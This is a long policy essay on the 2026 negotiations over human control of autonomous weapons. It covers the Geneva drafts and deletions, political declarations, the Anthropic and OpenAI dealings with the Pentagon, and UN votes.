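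The United States objected to this measure on practical and legal grounds, but not all of its other proposals weakened the text. The draft required that the people responsible for using a weapon "can" limit its effects. The American delegate considered this too weak because the law sometimes requires people to actually limit them. He also wanted the measures to cover directing the weapon at military objectives and changing the time or place of an attack.

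The American proposal was looser on deactivation, however. It replaced "in a timely manner" with an obligation to neutralize or deactivate a weapon, as far as feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. The delegate took this from the CCW's protocol on mines. The rule makes sense for a mine that remains in the ground after a battle, but it offers less protection if a weapon still has a military purpose and has started to attack the wrong targets.

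On 3 September the chair circulated a revised report. He told that day's meeting, according to the UN transcript, that it kept the requirement for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability and clarified those terms. But he removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. Some governments would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He left the subject for possible future negotiations.

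The new version also weakened the December text's requirement that states ensure people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. It required only that these could be understood. The chair explained that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. That is true, but a weapon with a clear manual can be understandable even if no one in the unit operating it has read the manual.

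Switzerland called the revised text a "minimum substantive basis" and urged delegates not to delete anything else of substance. Brazil said weakening it further would be untenable. South Korea's delegate thought the group had already reached its goal.

### What the final report contains

The group's report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had asked delegates to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the 128 countries had agreed on a text that was not yet public.

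When the chair presented the report the following week, he described a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records him saying that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgment and sets out relevant measures. Human Rights Watch put "human" back before "control" when it summarized the same requirement as "human control and judgment".

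The report became public on 14 September. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compared it with the rolling text of 5 June and found that many safeguards had been removed.

| Provision | December 2025 text | July draft and September changes | Adopted report, after Hankyoreh 21, Human Rights Watch and the chair's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control", then reversed | Softened to "control and human judgment" |
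| Responsible chain of command | Included | Included | No deletion reported |
| Human assessment of legal obligations | Included | Included; the United States proposed assessing anticipated effects instead | Unclear; the *Washington Post* reported the removal of a human review of targets |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Included | Deleted |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Included, without figures | Included, without figures | No deletion reported |
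| Limit on number of engagements | Included | In the July draft, but not in the chair's 1 September revision | Deleted |
| Human approval for changes to mission parameters | Included | Included | Deleted |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation and/or an automatic mechanism | Timely deactivation or neutralization | No deletion reported |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Removed by July | Deleted before the final session |
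| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Added | Deleted |
| Understanding of a weapon's effects | People must understand them | It must be possible to understand them | Softened |
| Ban on use when effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Included | Deleted |
| Restraint on making and transferring unlawful weapons | Included | Removed by the chair on 3 September | Deleted |
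| Review of significant modifications | Included | Included in the June text | Deleted |

For supporters of control over effects, the most damaging deletion may be that of the ban on unforeseeable effects. Israel had been willing to keep the word "limited" but not "anticipated". It argued that IHL requires attackers to make a reasonable effort, with the information they have, to assess expected harm, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects in order to use it lawfully. The United States thought the ban duplicated the general requirement to obey the law. Austria was baffled because the provision had long been in the text and no delegation had questioned it.

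Indiscriminate weapons remain illegal under existing law despite the deletion of the ban. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report retains restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL. But engineers and commanders lose the ban's guidance on what to look for in an autonomous weapon, which a general instruction to obey the law does not provide.

The argument over predictability was partly about definitions. On 2 September, Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied the next day that engineers already used them. The representative defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behavior, and explainability as understanding them in foreseeable conditions of use. If a drone hit an ambulance, traceability would let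 investigators recover what its camera had recorded and how the software had classified the vehicle, and explainability would help them work out why the software had classified it that way.

Turkey objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan agreed, but pointed out that nobody was asking for it. The draft had required only adequate predictability, so Turkey's objection was a better reason to discuss how much was adequate than to remove the requirement. Moon Ah-young, who heads the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO and observed the talks, told Hankyoreh 21 that its deletion would make it harder to find out what went wrong after an accident.

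Human Rights Watch also reported that the final text removed references to design and development and narrowed its legal scope to "only international humanitarian law". The claim about legal scope seems slightly too strong, because the chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", follows an American proposal that several governments thought would cover other rules. Norway understood it to include human rights law where that applies in war, and Australia mentioned the law on state responsibility. The narrower scope still leaves out policing outside armed conflict.

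### Who removed the safeguards?

On 26 September the *Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had forced the removal of important safeguards on the last day of the talks. It cited documents it had seen and three people familiar with the discussions. Neither government answered its questions. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the article, lists three of the safeguards: a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack.

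The drafts support the first claim well. The chair's text still included the words "predictability" and "reliability" on the morning of 3 September, but neither appears in the adopted report, so someone removed them during the last two days.

The claim about ethics also fits the record, although the United States had publicly proposed on 1 September to replace that provision with one that did not mention ethics. The replacement would have required an assessment of a weapon's anticipated effects, including civilian deaths and injuries. Israel and China also proposed cuts that would have removed the reference to ethics.

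The third claim is harder to match to any draft. The December text required "assessment of legal obligations by a human", especially of the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A commander could make that assessment before launch, without seeing any target the weapon later selected. A duty to review every target that AI identified would have been far stricter, ruling out most uses of a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. The *Post* may have been describing the December clause in broader terms.

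Its account of the closed session is consistent with the public transcript. On Friday 4 September the chair suspended the formal meeting and told delegates to meet in a different room at 7:30 p.m. to finalize and adopt the report. According to IANS, the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours that day revising the document, after the UN switched off its cameras and observers left. Each had about ten legal experts. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary, adds that the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up.

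Negotiators also deleted the paragraph on mission parameters, a change IANS does not mention. The paragraph was apparently still in the draft on Friday, because the United Nations transcript records Turkey's delegate saying, before the public part of that day's meeting ended, that it did not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within limits a person had already authorized. Hankyoreh 21 did not find the paragraph in the final report, so negotiators probably removed it in the closed session.

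Other changes happened earlier and more openly. The restriction to military objects was gone by July, the chair's revision no longer included the number of engagements by 1 September, and the chair himself announced the removal of the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Like Russia and the United States, Israel, India and Turkey wanted a weaker text, and all three publicly objected to some of the provisions that later disappeared.

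The *Post* was therefore right on an important point, but its account of the last day does not explain every loss in the table. At the following week's meeting, Austria's delegate complained about deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, but still considered the report a solid basis for negotiations.

The American role is striking because some of the deleted provisions resemble the Pentagon's own directive, as the Chinese summary also notes. The United States was apparently willing to impose such rules on its own armed forces but not to accept them in a text that might become the basis of a treaty.

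## Human control in political declarations and military AI contracts since 2023

Governments have been more willing to endorse a human role in non-binding documents than in binding ones. Since 2023 they have done so in a US declaration, at three international summits and in talks between the United States and China. In 2026 the human role also became an issue in contracts between the Pentagon and AI companies, which are binding on the parties.

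### The American declaration

The United States unveiled its Political Declaration on military AI in The Hague on 16 February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) quotes the American rationale that using such technology responsibly is "a shared challenge". The declaration covers every military use of AI, from supply software to weapons.

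The February version, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), calls for armed forces to use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". The word "human" describes the chain of command, so a general far from the battlefield could satisfy this requirement. The declaration also says states should ensure that their personnel take appropriate care with military AI, including appropriate levels of human judgment. The American government was willing to use the word "control" for nuclear weapons, the one kind of weapon where it wanted a firm rule, and the declaration says states should keep human control and involvement in every action critical to a decision to use them.

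The November version, which other governments endorsed, omits both the nuclear clause and the phrase about human judgment. It still asks for appropriate care, and it asks states to train people well enough to make judgments that fit the context and to build in safeguards, such as a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These practices are useful, but the document was supposed to spread American practice abroad, and the Pentagon built its own policy on the missing phrase about human judgment.

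Support for the declaration grew quickly. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, and *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the number at 47 later that month. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 endorsing states by March 2024 and said they were planning working groups on the declaration's ten measures. The declaration is not legally binding, but a summary in the AI policy database AGORA, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, uses the verbs "requires" and "mandates", which could lead readers to overestimate what the states had accepted.

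### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The declaration was announced at a side event to the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted. South Korea hosted the second summit in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. Each summit produced a voluntary document.

| Document | The human role | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Appropriate levels of human judgment; human control over nuclear decisions | An American proposal |
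| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Appropriate care by trained personnel | 32 states at first, 58 a year later |
| The Hague, Call to Action, 2023 | People remain responsible and accountable for decisions | More than 50 states, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Appropriate human involvement, including measures on judgment and control over the use of force | More than 60 states, including the United States but not China |
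| A Coruña, Pathways to Action, 2026 | Appropriate human involvement; decision-support systems do not replace human judgment | 45 states, with neither the United States nor China |

Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says on its page about the summits that the Seoul blueprint covers "meaningful human control", but the blueprint's wording is closer to the American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Spain, the host of the next summit, apparently saw no harm in treating the two phrases as equivalent, although diplomats in Geneva had argued over the difference for a decade.

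The A Coruña document, REAIM (2026), addresses the human role mainly in one paragraph. It states that AI systems that support decisions should not replace human judgment, and that the degree and type of human involvement should be "appropriate" to the operational context, the system's function and capabilities, the risks and benefits, and human factors "such as training and fatigue". This is the American argument for flexibility with a longer list of circumstances. The document does not specify whether each factor calls for more human involvement or less. One commander might decide that a crew awake for twenty hours should not approve a computer's targets, while another might let the computer attack by itself because the crew is too tired to help.

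The paragraph is also about tools that advise people. The document mentions autonomous weapons only in the name of the Geneva group and never uses the phrase "human control". It is firmer on responsibility, which it assigns to states and individuals "rather than machines and algorithms", and it says governments should avoid creating accountability gaps. To make that practical, REAIM recommends clear chains of command, digital forensics, and audit trails that strengthen "traceability, explainability and oversight". Seven months later, negotiators in Geneva deleted traceability and explainability from their report. Governments can more easily accept such terms in the REAIM document because it only invites them to act "as applicable".

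*A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists among its supporters governments that disagreed with one another in Geneva that September. Austria, Ireland and Pakistan wanted more than a judgment made before launch. Singapore objected to Ireland's sentence about acting on judgments after launch, and Turkey denied that the Geneva wording set any new legal standard. All five could support the declaration without settling the disagreement.

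Fewer states supported this document than its predecessors. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The count had reached 40 three weeks later, when RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, published a commentary, and it has since risen to 45. According to the commentary, this was the first time that neither the United States nor China supported a summit's outcome document, and it is doubtful that there will be a fourth summit. Russia, India and Israel are not on the Spanish list either. The document placed so few demands on weapons designers that the paragraph on the human role is unlikely to explain these absences alone. A norm for military AI has limited effect if the two countries with the strongest AI industries do not support it.

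### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The United States and China discussed military AI directly in November 2026, when President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described an agreement on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes his remarks. He called AI "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

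Bessent gave more than one version of the commitment. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then added in the same sentence that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The differences matter for a weapon such as the munition that searches for radars for two hours. Its choice of a radar is arguably a military decision by a machine, so the broadest version would require a person to be involved when it chooses. Under the narrowest version, a general's order for the whole operation would be enough. A single strike on a radar might not count as "major" at all. A person can also be involved without controlling anything, like the person pressing a button in Article 36's example.

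The Chinese account also differs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He was speaking about AI in general, and the official report does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed. The report carried by AsiaOne relies on Bessent's television interview for the agreement on military decisions and cites no written text.

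The leaders may well have agreed to something they did not write down, but nobody can hold either military to a sentence that exists in three spoken versions, and a Chinese officer has no reason to think that Bessent's words describe Chinese policy. The two governments have put a narrower promise in writing before. After Xi met President Biden in Lima in 2024, the White House stated that both had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. That statement specifies which decision people must keep, although it is not a treaty either.

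The written results of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 were procedural. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an autonomous drone strayed towards a Chinese ship, an American officer could use such a channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack, which might do more good than an undefined promise of human involvement.

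### Anthropic's refusal

A company that sells AI to a military can set its own conditions on how it is used. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the second exception in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defense, but argued that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not argue that a machine must never select a human target, so Anthropic's position differs from that of the campaign groups. Its objection, unlike the one based on dignity, is that the product is unfit for a particular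 use, and better test results could in principle remove it.

Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, and that they would not let a company dictate how the military makes operational decisions. If the department had no such plans, the exception would have restricted it little in practice. Its stronger argument was that Congress, the president and the courts determine what the armed forces may do. Voters can replace the president and members of Congress, but they did not elect Anthropic. A commander also cannot stop during a missile attack to ask a supplier whether a defensive system is "fully autonomous" under a contract, and the department might face a different definition from every supplier.

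These are serious objections to letting a company supervise operations, but they are less persuasive against a company that declines to sell its product for one purpose, as manufacturers often do when they think a use would be unsafe. The department can still buy from another company or build its own system. The appeal to law is also weaker here because American law has no general rule on how much human control an autonomous weapon needs. A contract for all lawful purposes therefore leaves that question almost entirely to department policy, which the department can rewrite.

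The negotiations failed, and the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that restricts a company's role in defense work. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* calls Anthropic officially blacklisted. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

### The clause in OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day after Amodei's statement. It published the main terms and its reasons in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company argued that the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adopting them, and that AI companies should work closely with the democratic process. It also wanted to calm relations between the government and the industry. It asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms, and told the government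 that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

One of OpenAI's three red lines is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exceptions. The contract, however, permits "all lawful purposes" but bars the department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control". This restriction has no effect unless such a requirement exists.

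In the sentence after this clause, the contract cites Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive mentions an operator's control over target selection only when it defines semi-autonomous weapons, and it does not require human control over autonomous ones. A lawyer who read the two documents literally could conclude that the directive never triggers the clause.

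A court might prefer a more generous reading, since parties seldom write a clause they expect to have no effect. "Human control" could be shorthand for whatever human role the directive requires. The department would then breach the contract if it used OpenAI's model to direct a weapon that gave its commander no chance to exercise appropriate judgment, or one that had skipped a required senior review. The directive already forbids both. The drone that searches a half-abandoned village and attacks people who appear to carry rifles would satisfy the directive if senior officials approved it in both reviews, and this clause would then not stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

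The clause has more effect where another law is stricter. The 1987 statute on ballistic missile defense allows lethal force only after an "affirmative human decision", which is close enough to human control that the clause probably applies. The clause would repeat the statute's prohibition, but it would also let OpenAI terminate the contract if the department violated it.

The word "independently" narrows the clause further. If an officer approved a mission against a column of vehicles and the model then assigned a missile to each vehicle, the department could say that the officer directed the weapons and the model only helped. The contract's next sentence requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment, which also implies that the military may put AI in such weapons.

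The department accepted plainer wording on domestic surveillance. On 2 March the two sides added a provision that forbids intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", and the department confirmed that this prohibits deliberate tracking. The two sides did not make a similar amendment to the weapons clause.

### Safeguards outside the clause

OpenAI relies on other safeguards besides the clause. Its models run only in the cloud, where the company keeps control of the safety software. It does not install them on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer, which it argues a fully autonomous weapon would require. Classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses, are supposed to let the company verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work with the department. The company therefore says the military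 could not use its models to power autonomous weapons under this agreement.

This is a good answer for a small drone under heavy jamming, which cannot reach a distant data center and so must carry its own software. But whether a weapon is autonomous does not depend on where its computer is. A model in a data center could sort through images from several aircraft, choose a truck and send its coordinates to a launcher over a working link. If nobody reviewed the choice, the network as a whole would have selected and attacked a target.

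A classifier would have trouble detecting this because the model might receive the same images and produce the same coordinates whether its output went to an analyst or a launcher. OpenAI's engineers could tell the difference if they knew how the department had connected the system, so their access is at least as important as the software. The safeguards probably exclude more weapons than the contract's wording does, but outsiders cannot check them in classified operations.

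OpenAI maintains that the department would have to respect the current standards even after relaxing them, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes that this claim appears to be wrong, based on the published wording, Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on American contract law. The published text only partly supports OpenAI. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", which could mean the policy in force on the day the military uses the model.

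Trump's order in June to revise the directive gave that disagreement more practical importance. If a new version dropped the senior reviews, OpenAI would argue that its contract still required them, and the department could argue that it did not. Even if OpenAI prevailed, the contract would preserve only the 2023 rules, which allow senior officials to approve any kind of autonomous weapon.

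## Does vague wording let states avoid prohibitions?

Some supporters of a treaty suspect that vague wording makes it easier for a government to praise human control in Geneva while continuing to build weapons that choose their own targets. If they are right, "human judgment and control" is constructive ambiguity that mainly benefits the states that want to keep such weapons.

### The charge in five steps

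The suspicion is easier to check as a series of steps. Governments would:

1. agree that people must keep some role in the use of force;
2. leave the word that sets the amount, such as "meaningful" or "appropriate", undefined;
3. apply the requirement to a weapon's whole life cycle, from design to disposal, instead of to each attack;
4. describe duties as optional measures;
5. put off deciding whether any of it will be law.

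A government that had taken every step could field the munition that searches for radars for two hours without a radio link and still claim to support human control. It could truthfully say that its engineers exercised judgment when they wrote the target profile, that a shorter time limit was only one of several available measures, and that the text was not law.

All five steps appear in the record. Almost every government in the talks accepts a human role, but no agreed text specifies how much control is enough. By July 2026, the central phrase no longer included an adjective that could be defined.

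It is less clear that shifting the focus from each attack to the life cycle weakens the standard. In September, according to the United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka's delegate called the word "indirect" a "critical legal loophole" because it would let an army count programming before a mission as control. But Norway, which wants prohibitions, also proposed that people could exercise control "at different stages of the system's life cycle". Its proposal also required that they be able to act on a new judgment when circumstances change. Life-cycle wording weakens the standard only if it replaces attention to each attack, and Norway's version would have prevented that.

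Bangladesh's delegate complained about the fourth step, warning that expressions such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" risk "turning essential safeguards into options", while Israel wanted the safeguards to be optional.

In 2023, the CCW's members asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing on the talks, calls that mandate "a carefully crafted formula".

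None of this proves that vague wording is why no ban exists. A government determined to keep its autonomous weapons might have refused a ban under any wording, and the consensus rule would have let it veto one. If vagueness prevents a ban, states that have these weapons should accept vague texts and resist precise ones. If military interest and the veto prevent it, those states should also block a vague text once it starts to lead towards a treaty.

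### How the Review Conference weakened its mandate

When the CCW's members began their Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026, they disagreed about what should follow the experts' September report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that experts negotiate a new protocol over twenty-five days in 2027. Even these governments, the most eager for a treaty, kept its content open. Their proposal contained no specific prohibitions or restrictions and left the negotiators to build on the September report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*.

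Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee responsible for the mandate, allowed more time. He proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States and Russia had made clear they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

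According to JURIST, the United States argued at the conference for voluntary norms instead of immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law covers these weapons. It also cited its 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defense interests.

A clear majority supported Schialer's plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028 early in the week. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reconstructed how the closed negotiations then removed most of what made it a plan for a treaty.

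| Stage | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate, with a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol; then a mixed instrument presumed to be a protocol; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
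| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols attached. Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized any negotiations. The conference ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes the *Guardian*'s report. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

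Løvold clearly sympathizes with the treaty's supporters, and he learned some of this from delegates in the hallways. But if his account is right, the last night of the conference is strong evidence for the veto explanation. The dispute was about whether to negotiate law, so a better definition of human control would not have resolved it. Russia could veto negotiations and didn't need to rely on vague wording.

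The conference's mandate was ambiguous because of the word "instrument", not the word "control". An instrument can be a treaty or a set of guidelines, so both sides could accept the mandate while expecting different results. The treaty's supporters made most of the concessions because a veto had already blocked what they wanted, so the vague wording resulted from their defeat and did not cause it.

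Vague wording may still cause delay. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In October, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Whether the Swiss or the campaigners are right depends largely on what happens in 2028, when Russia and the United States can each still block a protocol.

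### What the General Assembly votes show

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, so its votes give some idea of what governments would support if no single state had a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
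| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report from the Secretary-General, drawing on a wide range of views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Complete the Geneva elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | "Advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The figures for the first three years come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and Stop Killer Robots (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Løvold. The full Assembly votes again some weeks later. It adopted the first resolution with 152 votes in favor and the second with 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, an online forum post. The third passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN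 General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

The requests grew from a report in 2023 to negotiations in 2026, but support hardly changed. If governments had voted yes only because the early requests were so modest, some should have dropped out by 2026, so this counts against a simple version of the charge. The comparison with Geneva also suggests that the consensus rule matters a great deal, because a few members blocked the CCW from advancing to negotiations less than a month after 163 governments asked it to.

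A government risks little by voting for a resolution, however, because the resolution does not bind anyone. The 2026 resolution also used the word "instrument" without specifying that it had to be legally binding. By September, Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' positions, had counted 130 states in favor of a binding instrument. Even if all 130 voted yes in October, at least 33 yes votes came from governments that the group had not recorded as supporting a binding instrument. Vague wording probably helped to attract these votes, though some of these governments may favor a treaty and not have declared it.

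Automated Decision Research also examined the 26 countries that spoke most often in the experts' March 2026 session. Thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position, though each of those five had spoken at least five times. Governments would behave like those five if they were using vague wording to avoid prohibitions, but the other 21 had declared a position.

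Opponents have also been willing to vote no, although a government that wanted to look supportive while avoiding a treaty could have abstained. Five states voted no in 2023: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. According to a United Nations record of that meeting, Russia's delegate announced in advance that his country would vote against the whole resolution and several of its paragraphs. Five states also voted no in 2026: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

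### Ten governments compared

The table compares what ten governments have said about the human role with their position on binding rules and their first and latest votes in the First Committee. "Not against" means the government was not one of the five opponents in 2026.

| State | Human role | Binding rules | 2023 vote | 2026 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Control and human judgment are part of complying with IHL | Opposes; prefers voluntary norms | For | Against |
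| Russia | People must exercise judgment and control, but each state decides how | Opposes | Against | Against |
| Israel | Judgment and control are possible means of compliance | Opposes | Abstained | Against |
| India | Compliance requires control and human judgment | Prefers voluntary commitments | Against | Not against |
| Turkey | Supports human control as a policy | Denies that the Geneva wording sets a new standard | Abstained | Not against |
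| China | Human control should be the core of the text | Supports banning a narrowly defined class | Abstained | Not against |
| Pakistan | People must be able to act on their judgments | Supports | For | Not against |
| Norway | People must keep the central role in using force | Supports prohibitions and regulations | For | Not against |
| Belgium | First wanted "meaningful human control" | Supports; co-sponsored the one-year plan | For | Not against |
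| Ireland | People must be able to act on their judgments throughout the operation | Supports; co-sponsored the one-year plan | For | Not against |

All ten states, including Russia and Norway, endorse a human role in controlling weapons, so that endorsement is almost no guide to whether a state will accept binding rules. This supports the first step of the charge that vague wording lets states avoid prohibitions.

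The votes fit the rival explanation better, because neither the American nor the Indian change in position depended on a new definition of human control. American policy on the human role has used the same phrase since 2012, but the United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2026 one. By then, the resolution's request had become more demanding and a new administration had taken office. India moved in the other direction. It opposed the first resolution, abstained on the second and supported the third, while remaining skeptical of fixed duties.

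Governments that want to keep these weapons see a risk in vague wording as well as an advantage, because an undefined term can acquire a stricter meaning later, through a court decision or the practice of other states. Israel worried that others would read "human judgment and control" too strictly, and Norway acknowledged that some governments thought the phrase had "the hallmark of a new legal standard".

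### China's narrow ban

China has supported a ban since 2018, when it told the Geneva group that it wanted to prohibit the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its proposal did not cover developing them. In a position paper that year, it gave such weapons five basic characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention or control throughout the whole task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
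- They kill and injure regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

Few weapons that an army would want have all five characteristics. The radar-hunting munition cannot be stopped after launch, but it attacks only radars and does not learn. The drone that searches a half-abandoned village selects people by their shape and apparent weapon, so it does not attack indiscriminately, even if it often selects the wrong people. A ship's gun in automatic mode can be switched off. All three select and engage targets by themselves, but China's ban would not cover any of them.

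The fourth characteristic by itself makes a weapon unlawful to use, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China would therefore give up very little under its own proposal. The ban would have some value as a first agreement that other states might later extend, and it could discourage engineers from building weapons that nobody can predict or stop. But it would not restrict most of the weapons under debate.

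Precise wording that covers too little can help a state avoid a prohibition as much as vague wording can. The five characteristics in China's position are fairly specific, yet a government can use them to support a ban without giving up its weapons.

China also relies on open wording about duties. Besides opposing most of the proposed limits in September, its delegate considered the word "responsible" subjective and called legal obligations "internal affairs" on which there could be no uniform standard, according to the UN transcript. This part of its position fits the charge well, because China endorsed the general principle but resisted the details that would have let other governments check its compliance.

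### Military interest and the consensus rule

The rival explanation is that some governments consider autonomous weapons too useful to give up, and the CCW's procedure lets them prevent a ban. Any one of the CCW's 128 members can stop a protocol by objecting. Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, told Edwards (*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026) that only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument.

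The members also have trouble agreeing on matters unrelated to defining control, and choosing a different adjective would not have solved those problems. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the Review Conference. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025), the members had struggled even to find a country willing to preside over the conference, which was unsurprising because some states had used procedural arguments to prevent debate at earlier meetings. In March 2026, the Indian news site ThePrint carried a report that agreement was proving difficult even on non-binding elements.

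Governments also had more precise wording available. The ICRC had proposed banning weapons that target people and limiting other targets to objects that are military objectives by nature. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also called for a ban on targeting people, and for a ban on systems whose functioning and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The restriction to military objects had already disappeared from the Geneva draft by July, which suggests that vagueness was not the main obstacle to agreement. Precise wording made it easier for governments to see what they would lose, and those unwilling to lose it could object.

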